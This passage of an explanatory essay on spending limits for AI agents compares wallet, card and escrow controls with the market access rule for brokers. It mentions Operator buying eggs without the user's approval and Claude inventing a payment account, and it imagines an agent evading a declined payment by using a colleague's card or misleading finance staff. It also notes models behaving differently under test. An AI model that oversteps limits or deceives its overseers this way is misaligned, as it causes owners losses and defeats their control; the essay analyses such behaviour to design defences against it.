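The US crypto company Coinbase offers both. In its hosted wallets, Coinbase keeps the key in secure hardware, and the agent has to request a signature for each payment because the blockchain will not accept a payment without one. The developer who sets up the wallet writes a policy, such as a maximum of $100 per payment and a list of permitted recipients. Coinbase's software checks each requested payment against the policy and signs only those that comply.

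A limit on each payment does not limit the total, since 50 payments of $100 come to $5,000. The policy therefore also needs a cap on the total, or the wallet should hold only what the owner can afford to lose. The agent cannot change the policy by requesting a larger payment, but if the developer gives its program the administrator's credentials as well as permission to pay, it could rewrite the policy and then make the payment.

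Coinbase's "spend permissions" put the limit on the blockchain instead. The customer signs a permission that names the spender, the currency, an allowance, the length of the period it covers, and start and end dates. A program on the blockchain, known as a smart contract, then applies it. If S is what the agent has spent so far in the current period, v the new payment and A the allowance, the contract pays only if

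S + v ≤ A

Suppose the allowance is $100 a week in a cryptocurrency that tracks the dollar, and the agent has already spent $70 this week. A request for $40 would bring the total to $110, so the contract rejects it. It accepts a request for $25, which raises the total to $95. The total returns to zero at the start of the next week.

The blockchain processes these requests one after another, so two simultaneous requests cannot both use the same $30. This kind of single shared counter is too slow for a fast trading firm, but a delay of a second or two hardly matters when an agent is paying for a data subscription.

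The customer can revoke the permission. The agent cannot enlarge it unless it also has the key that controls the customer's whole wallet, in which case it can sign a larger permission or send the money directly. The contract counts each permission separately, so a customer who grants an agent two permissions of $100 a week has authorised $200 a week.

An allowance is harder to set in a cryptocurrency whose price changes. A customer who allows 0.05 ether a week when ether costs $2,000 has authorised $100 a week. If the price doubles, the contract still enforces the limit of 0.05 ether, but that is now worth $200, twice what the customer had in mind.

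### Comparison with the market access rule

The table compares these designs with five features of the market access rule.

| Feature of the rule | Robinhood trading account | Robinhood card | Mandates and tokens | Wallet limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preset ceiling | The deposit, plus an optional limit per trade in the app | A monthly limit, compulsory if the customer does not approve each purchase | A maximum for each mandate or token | A maximum per payment or per period |
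| Check before execution | Yes | Yes | Yes for tokens; for mandates, only if a firm that can refuse payment checks them | Yes |
| Aggregation across channels | That account only | That card only | Needs a separate count of all mandates or tokens | That wallet or permission only |
| Control outside the spender's reach | Yes, if the agent cannot move money into the account | Yes, if the agent cannot use the banking app | Yes, if the agent cannot sign mandates or request tokens by itself | Yes, if the agent has no administrator's credentials or main key |
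| Regular review | Left to the customer | Left to the customer | Not required, but permissions expire | Not required, but some permissions expire |

With all the designs, a spending limit can be set in advance and checked before the money moves. A customer with a $500 card limit has this protection, which Knight lacked in 2012.

The market access rule makes broker-dealers set limits for their customers, whereas customers set the limits for their own AI agents. Customers have good reason to choose a sensible limit because they bear the losses, but they have much less expertise than a broker's risk department. Someone who opens an account in a few taps is unlikely to estimate a worst-case loss or check how much the agent has needed in the past.

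Spending limits are weakest at controlling an agent's total spending across providers. Suppose a customer gives one agent a $1,000 trading account, a card with a $500 monthly limit and a wallet with an allowance of $100 a week. The agent can spend $1,600 in the first week and about $1,900 in the first four. If the customer also approves four tokens of $75 each, the four-week total rises to $2,200. Each provider enforces its own limit correctly but sees only the spending it handles. Brokers have the same problem with customers who trade through several firms.

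The customer could fix much of this by paying for everything from one account with a small balance. If the card and the tokens all drew on a prepaid account holding $600, their combined spending could not exceed $600, whatever the separate limits allowed. But genuine purchases would fail once the balance ran out, and the customer would have to top up the account more often.

None of the designs has an equivalent of the annual review and the chief executive's certificate. Robinhood tells customers they are responsible for monitoring the account and making sure the agent works as intended. An expiry date partly substitutes for a review because the customer has to decide whether to renew the permission, but many people would renew it without looking at what the agent had bought. A provider could make renewal more useful by showing how much of the limit the agent had used. A customer who saw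 that an agent with a $500 limit had never spent more than $80 in a month could lower the limit to $100.

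## What a spending limit does and does not contain

A spending limit that an agent cannot change works best against overspending and does much less against an agent that causes harm while spending little.

### Why the limit belongs outside the agent

A program can enforce a $200 daily limit by comparing the limit with what the day's total would be after each payment, regardless of the agent's reason for paying. It would reject a payment that brought the total to $210 whether the agent had misread a web page or a fraudster had fed it false instructions. An automatic capital threshold would have contained Knight's loss in the same way, even if nobody at the firm remembered what Power Peg was.

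This matters more for AI agents than for order routers, because engineers can read a router's code and, given time, find the fault. *Useful Is Not Governable*, a Substack essay by meelod, takes Knight's loss as a lesson for AI agents but also explains how agents differ from trading programs. A trading program takes only a few kinds of action, and anyone can see whether it bought or sold, while an AI agent takes many kinds and can give a plausible explanation for a bad one. An agent's behaviour can also change whenever its supplier updates the model, so a test it passed in March may not predict what it does in June.

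A spending limit outside the agent works even when the agent's reasoning is unclear or the agent is updated, because the check only compares two numbers. But it is poorly suited to the variety of things an agent can do, since a total in dollars covers only what the agent does with money.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a more general case for such limits. It was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which has no connection with Knight Capital. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing. They write that, to prevent a loss of control, people can either stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power or try to ensure that powerful systems do not act against human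 interests. They put most of their hope in the first approach.

A spending limit is a small example of their approach. If a company replaces its agent's model with a better one and leaves the card unchanged, the new model may choose better headphones but still cannot spend more than $200 a day. They also recommend borrowing established methods from other fields. One is "least privilege", the computer security principle that a user should have access only to what the task requires. Another is the fail-safe, which puts a system into a safe state when something breaks. A spending limit with a fail-safe would decline payments whenever the program that keeps the total is out of service.

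Marti, Lawrence and Steele, in *Constructing Envelopes*, use the engineering term "envelope" for a boundary that restricts how an algorithm interacts with its environment. A spending limit is an envelope around the agent's payments and does not restrict its other actions.

### The largest possible loss

Suppose an agent can spend up to $50 per purchase and $200 a day from an account that holds $1,000. It develops a fault and buys nothing but worthless goods, and its owner notices after three days. The agent can make four $50 purchases a day, so the most it can lose is $600. In general,

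maximum loss = the smaller of B and D × t

where B is the balance, D is the daily limit and t is the number of days before somebody stops the agent. During the first five days, the loss depends on the daily limit and on how quickly the owner notices, so checking the account twice as often helps as much as halving the limit. After five days the account is empty.

The limit per purchase is not in the formula, but it determines whether the $600 leaves in 12 payments or three, which affects how many chances the owner has to spot the fault. The formula assumes that "a day" means any 24 hours. If the limit instead resets at midnight, 72 hours of faulty buying can fall on four calendar days and cost $800.

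An automatic top-up, which refills the account from the owner's bank when the balance runs low, removes B from the formula. The loss then grows by $200 a day until somebody notices. The table shows the effect and extends the example to a company with 100 such agents. In the last row, the agents share a ceiling of $2,000 a day.

| Arrangement | Largest loss after 3 days | Largest loss after 30 days |
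|---|---|---|
| One agent, no top-up | $600 | $1,000 |
| One agent, automatic top-up | $600 | $6,000 |
| 100 agents, separate limits, no top-up | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| 100 agents, separate limits, automatic top-up | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| 100 agents, shared ceiling, automatic top-up | $6,000 | $60,000 |

The company's separate limits add up to $20,000 a day, just as separate limits at a broker's gateways add up across the firm. If each agent normally spends $15 a day, the whole group spends $1,500, and a shared ceiling of $2,000 would rarely block normal spending. But ten faulty agents spending $200 each could use up that ceiling and block the other 90.

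Suppose each of a company's 100 agents has a 1 percent chance of developing this fault in a given month. If the faults are independent, the company can expect about one faulty agent a month and a loss of up to $600. But if all 100 run on the same model and the fault comes from a bad update that affects them all at once, the company has a 1 percent chance each month of losing up to $60,000. The average monthly loss is the same, but a small company could easily survive losing $600 a month and might not survive losing $60,000 at once. Companies will often face the larger loss, because it is cheaper to run 100 copies of one agent than to maintain 100 different ones.

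The formula fails if the agent can borrow, since it can then lose more than the account holds. It also leaves out what a purchase commits the owner to later. An agent that makes the first $50 payment on a 12-month contract stays within every limit in the example, but may leave its owner owing another $550.

### Poor purchases within the limit

A spending limit does not improve an agent's choice of what to buy, and the agent can waste every dollar it is allowed to spend. Two early first-hand accounts describe errors that a limit would not have stopped.

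In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at *The Washington Post*, described asking Operator, an OpenAI agent that worked in a web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. The agent bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery charges. OpenAI had designed it to ask the user before completing a purchase, but it did not ask Fowler. A limit of $50 per purchase would not have stopped the payment.

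A few months later, Anthropic published a report on Project Vend, in which its AI model Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time it told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. A spending limit could have capped spending on the cubes, but it would not have prevented the payment error, because that error involved money owed to the shop.

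Brokers have the same difficulty. A capital threshold will not stop a purchase of the wrong company's shares, so firms also check individual orders. One check is that a router should never buy more shares than the parent order specified. That rule would have suited Fowler's case, because he had asked for a search and so had authorised no purchases. If a separate program had recorded that limit of zero before the agent started, it could have refused the first payment.

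A check of this kind, like the exact fields in a signed mandate, cannot show whether a coat is good value. Where only a person can judge, the owner can still make mistakes easier to correct. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest designing systems so that people can reverse what the AI does. For purchases, this could mean using only shops that give refunds.

The owner could also require the agent to stop after a set number of purchases until someone has reviewed them, as the EU's limit on repeated executions does for trading programs. With a stop after every five purchases, the agent in the example could lose $250 before anyone checked, instead of $600. An agent that chooses its own purchases can still lose money, but the limit keeps the loss to an amount the owner has decided to risk.

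### Harm out of proportion to the money

An agent can do serious damage without spending much. With a $200 limit, it could pay $10 for a bulk e-mail service and send patients' medical records to 5,000 strangers. It could delete a company's files without spending anything. Robinhood's trading agent can read details of all the customer's accounts, however small its deposit.

The essayist meelod considers this the strongest argument against using finance as a model. Markets put a price on everything that goes wrong, usually within seconds. A biased hiring decision or a misleading medical summary may do harm slowly, and nobody can say at what dollar figure a program should have stopped it. Meelod thinks finance can still suggest good questions, such as where the hard limits are and who is responsible for them, but can't provide a ready-made design.

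A company could also limit things other than money, for example by allowing an agent to send only 20 outside e-mails a day or read only 100 customer records. This extends the capital threshold to other kinds of harm, and it works when the harm builds up from many similar acts, as Knight's losses did. If an agent starts sending customers a wrong price, the e-mail limit means that 20 people receive it on the first day instead of 5,000.

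A limit on the number of actions does not help when a single action can do all the damage. One e-mail can contain the whole customer database, so only a limit of zero would prevent the leak. For actions like this, the owner has to withhold the permission or have a person approve each use. meelod's essay usefully separates what an agent may propose, what it may prepare, what it may carry out with approval and what it may never do. An agent that helps with purchasing might compare suppliers and draft the contract, while an employee signs it and releases the money.

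This objection means that the trading rules are a good model for controlling payments and some other acts that people can count, but offer little for an agent whose main danger lies in what it can read, say or delete. Relying on them could even make a company less safe, if managers who see a $200 limit conclude that the agent is harmless and give it the password to the customer database.

### Many agents reacting alike

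Many agents can move a market together while each stays within its limit. Finder reported that roughly 200,000 customers were using Robinhood's agents. Suppose each agent may buy $200 of shares a day. If 5 percent of them spend that amount on the same small company's shares on the same morning, they will spend $2 million in total. In a stock that normally trades $1 million a day, this would probably push the price up sharply, and no customer's limit would stop any of the orders.

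*Selling Spirals* (Frazier, 2024) describes how programs that read the same news can make the same mistake. In 2024 the taxi company Lyft published an earnings report that, because of a typing error, forecast a rise of 500 basis points (5 percentage points) in a measure of profit instead of 50. Trading algorithms quickly bought the shares, which rose 60 percent in after-hours trading before people noticed the error. Frazier also recounts a warning from Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, that investigators might trace a future financial crisis to a single AI model or data source on which many firms had relied.

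The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Frazier quotes in reply, expects the number of models to grow and trading strategies to become more varied as a result. Firms that use something distinctive should also earn more for their clients, which gives them a reason to differ. This is plausible for professional traders but less convincing for retail customers, who will mostly use whatever their broker offers. The agents in Robinhood's app, for example, run on models from just two companies.

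The market access rule has the same gap. It requires each broker to control its own orders but does not cover the case where a thousand brokers all sell at once. Exchanges handle that separately, with price bands for single stocks and trading halts for the whole market. Spending limits on individual agents therefore need to be paired with a similar control that covers many agents at once, and the Bank of England has begun to consider one.

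In *Agents of change* (2026), a speech at a European Central Bank forum in June, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said that trading firms so far mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. She warned that this could change quickly, and that agents responding in similar ways to the same triggers could make prices swing more sharply when markets are under stress. The Bank of England, Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are running experiments in simulated markets to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

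Breeden said this work could explore several remedies, such as building public policy goals into agents' objectives. Authorities might also need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She raised this as a research question and did not propose a particular design.

Anyone designing such a halt would have to decide whose trading it stops. A halt for everyone is simple, and US exchanges already have one, but it also prevents people from buying at the low price. A halt for AI agents alone would require exchanges to recognise their orders. EU firms that trade by algorithm must already be able to trace each order to an algorithm, trader or client, so some of this information exists. But an order from a retail customer's own agent may look exactly like one the customer typed. Either kind of halt would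 also have the side effects of a broker's kill switch on a much larger scale, such as leaving traders with half of a planned transaction.

Other proposals would act earlier. Albert Kyle, who studied market crashes for the Brady Commission, suggested that traders submit a single order stating how many shares they want and the maximum speed at which they will buy them. The exchange would fill the order gradually through the day. If the agents in the example each spread $200 over six hours, other investors would have time to notice the rising price and sell. Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, proposed that large institutions send regulators encrypted reports of their activity. Regulators could calculate the total without learning what each institution had reported. Frazier wrote that none of these ideas had gained much support from regulators.

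### More requests than people can judge

An owner who does not trust an agent might want to approve every payment. If 100 agents each make 30 purchases a day, the owner would have 3,000 requests to review. Even at 20 seconds each, which leaves little time to check a purchase, the reviews would take almost 17 hours, more than two people's full working days.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that requiring a human to approve every action usually destroys much of the benefit of automation. In their view, either the reviewer starts approving actions without scrutiny, or competitors with a less safe system win the business. Breeden also thinks it is unrealistic to rely on a human for every action an agent takes. Such a check can fail badly even with a trained professional and a great deal of money at stake, as it did when Citigroup's trader dismissed 711 warnings without reading the whole list.

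This objection applies mainly to approvals, and it strengthens the case for limits. Brokers' staff decide in advance how much a router may trade, and software applies that decision thousands of times a second, so no one approves each child order. A person who sets a $200 daily limit for an AI agent likewise makes one considered decision instead of many hurried ones.

Limits can also reduce the number of requests to something a person can handle. Suppose the company lets its agents pay familiar shops up to $50 without asking, and sends everything else to an employee. If that leaves 2 percent of the 3,000 payments, the employee could judge all 60 in two hours at two minutes each, which is enough time to ask what each purchase is for.

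The agents could avoid this review by splitting a $90 purchase into two payments of $45, so the program should add up each day's payments to the same shop before deciding whether to ask for a review. The choice of reviewer also matters, because an employee whose bonus depends on how fast the agents work has the same reason to approve payments without checking them as a trader has to loosen a limit.

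### Agents that go past their authority

Knight's router could not look for a way round a limit, so a check that blocked its orders would have kept blocking them for as long as the router sent them. An AI agent that is blocked may try another way to reach its goal. Suppose a company tells an agent to have an exhibition stand ready by Friday, and the agent's card declines a $300 payment for timber. The agent might use a colleague's card number that it finds in an old e-mail, order the timber on account and have the supplier send an invoice the following week, or give the finance department a misleading reason to raise its limit. It could do any of these things without ill intent, because each would help to finish the stand.

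Breeden warned that agents' objectives might drift from the original ones, and noted evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real-life situations.

Unlike Knight's router, an AI agent might try to escape its limits. This difference matters less when comparing agents' spending limits with the market access rule, because the SEC wrote the rule for customers who might also try to escape their limits. The closest parallel in the trading cases is David Miller, the Rochdale trader, who got past his limit because Morgan Stanley's staff raised it.

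A request for a higher limit should go to someone who checks the reason with a person rather than relying on the agent's account. The agent's owner should keep card numbers and passwords out of any mailbox or folder the agent can read, and tell suppliers that only named employees may order on account. If a payment fails and the agent tries another way to make the same purchase, software could suspend the agent at once, just as it could suspend a router that sends one child order too many.

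Researchers disagree about how long such measures will hold. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in outside controls depends on their prediction that AI systems will not become much more capable than people using AI. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argues in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that control is not enough without alignment, which means giving AI systems goals that match what people want. The group expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and to become capable of things people assume it cannot do.

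For a spending limit, the disagreement is about whether the agent can defeat the system that holds the total. To exceed a limit on a payment company's servers, an agent has to obtain someone's credentials, persuade a person to help or find a flaw in the company's software. The owner can guard against the first two, but only the payment company can fix the third. If an agent were good enough at finding such flaws, the limit would again depend on the agent's cooperation. A small limit on a prepaid account is still worth having in the meantime, because most agent errors, like the purchase of Fowler's eggs, involve no attempt to evade anything.

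### Escrow and insurance for the remaining losses

A spending limit caps the owner's loss, but the owner still bears it. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to share that loss. Its Agentic Risk Standard is a set of rules for paying agents that do jobs for customers. The rules combine escrow, in which a third party holds money until agreed conditions are met, with optional insurance. Two of the paper's authors work for t54.ai, whose developers host the standard's software, so both have an interest in the standard's success.

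The standard treats the fee for a job separately from any money the agent needs in order to do it. For a set of slides, the customer risks only the fee, and escrow is enough. For a currency exchange, the customer must hand over the money before anyone can tell whether the job has gone well. In the paper's example, a customer called Andy wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars:

1. Andy's assistant agent and the agent offering the service agree on the task, a fee of $2 and what counts as success.
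2. The $2 goes into escrow, where the service agent cannot reach it.
3. An underwriter, a firm that takes on risk for a payment, offers to insure the $10 for a premium of $0.20. It also requires the service agent to post $1 as collateral.
4. Andy pays the premium, the service agent posts the collateral, and the system releases the $10.
5. The service agent exchanges the money and submits the bank's receipt.
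6. An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement. If the job succeeded, the service agent gets the fee and its collateral back. If the job failed, Andy gets the fee back, and he can claim for the lost $10 if the policy covers that kind of failure.

If Andy declines the premium or the service agent refuses to post collateral, the job can go ahead only if Andy personally signs to accept the risk. The standard can also reduce how often the customer has to approve payments. When an assistant agent placed the order, releasing the money requires approval from that agent and from either the customer or the underwriter. The underwriter has good reason to look carefully because it has to pay for a failure, but the customer still has to agree to buy the insurance.

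The premium depends on how often agents fail. If M is the money at risk, p the estimated chance of failure, c the share of M that the service agent posts as collateral and λ an addition for the underwriter's costs and profit, the paper sets the premium at

premium = p × (1 − c) × M × (1 + λ)

For a $100 job with a 15 percent chance of failure, 40 percent collateral and a 20 percent addition, the premium is $10.80. Few people would pay that to insure an ordinary purchase. If the chance of failure were 1 percent, the same cover would cost 72 cents. This kind of insurance therefore suits agents that are already fairly reliable.

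Hua and colleagues tested the standard in a simulation of 5,000 jobs, using an assumed average failure rate of 15 percent rather than one taken from real agents. When the underwriter charged only its expected costs, customers insured about 45 percent of jobs and their losses fell by 61 percent, but the underwriter ran out of money. When it doubled the premium, customers insured only about 13 percent of jobs and their losses fell by 24 percent. Requiring collateral also prevented some failures, because some risky jobs did not go ahead.

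The 61 percent figure overstates how much customers as a group gained, because the simulation counts an insured customer's loss as zero and does not subtract the premium. The scheme also depends heavily on good estimates of risk. In the extreme case where the underwriter missed every likely failure, the formula set the premium at zero, most customers took the insurance, and the underwriter ended up more than $67,000 short, which would have left a real underwriter unable to pay the claims.

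An insurer would need a long record of agent failures to do better, and nobody has one yet. The standard also cannot compensate for harm that has no agreed price, such as a breach of privacy or a false statement about someone. Insurance therefore shares the main weakness of spending limits. Hua and colleagues leave those harms to later research.

Limits and insurance support each other. An insurer needs to know the most it might have to pay, and a limit can set that figure. The insurer could cover the agent in the earlier example for the full $600. If the agent had automatic top-ups and no reliable monitoring, the insurer would have to cap the payout and leave the rest of the loss with the owner. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on how insurers could cover AI agents, suggests that underwriters would know from a recognised standard which controls to verify. A lapsed certificate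 could also give the insurer grounds to refuse a claim, as can already happen with cyber insurance. If such a standard banned automatic top-ups, an owner who switched them back on without telling the insurer might discover only after a loss that the policy no longer paid.
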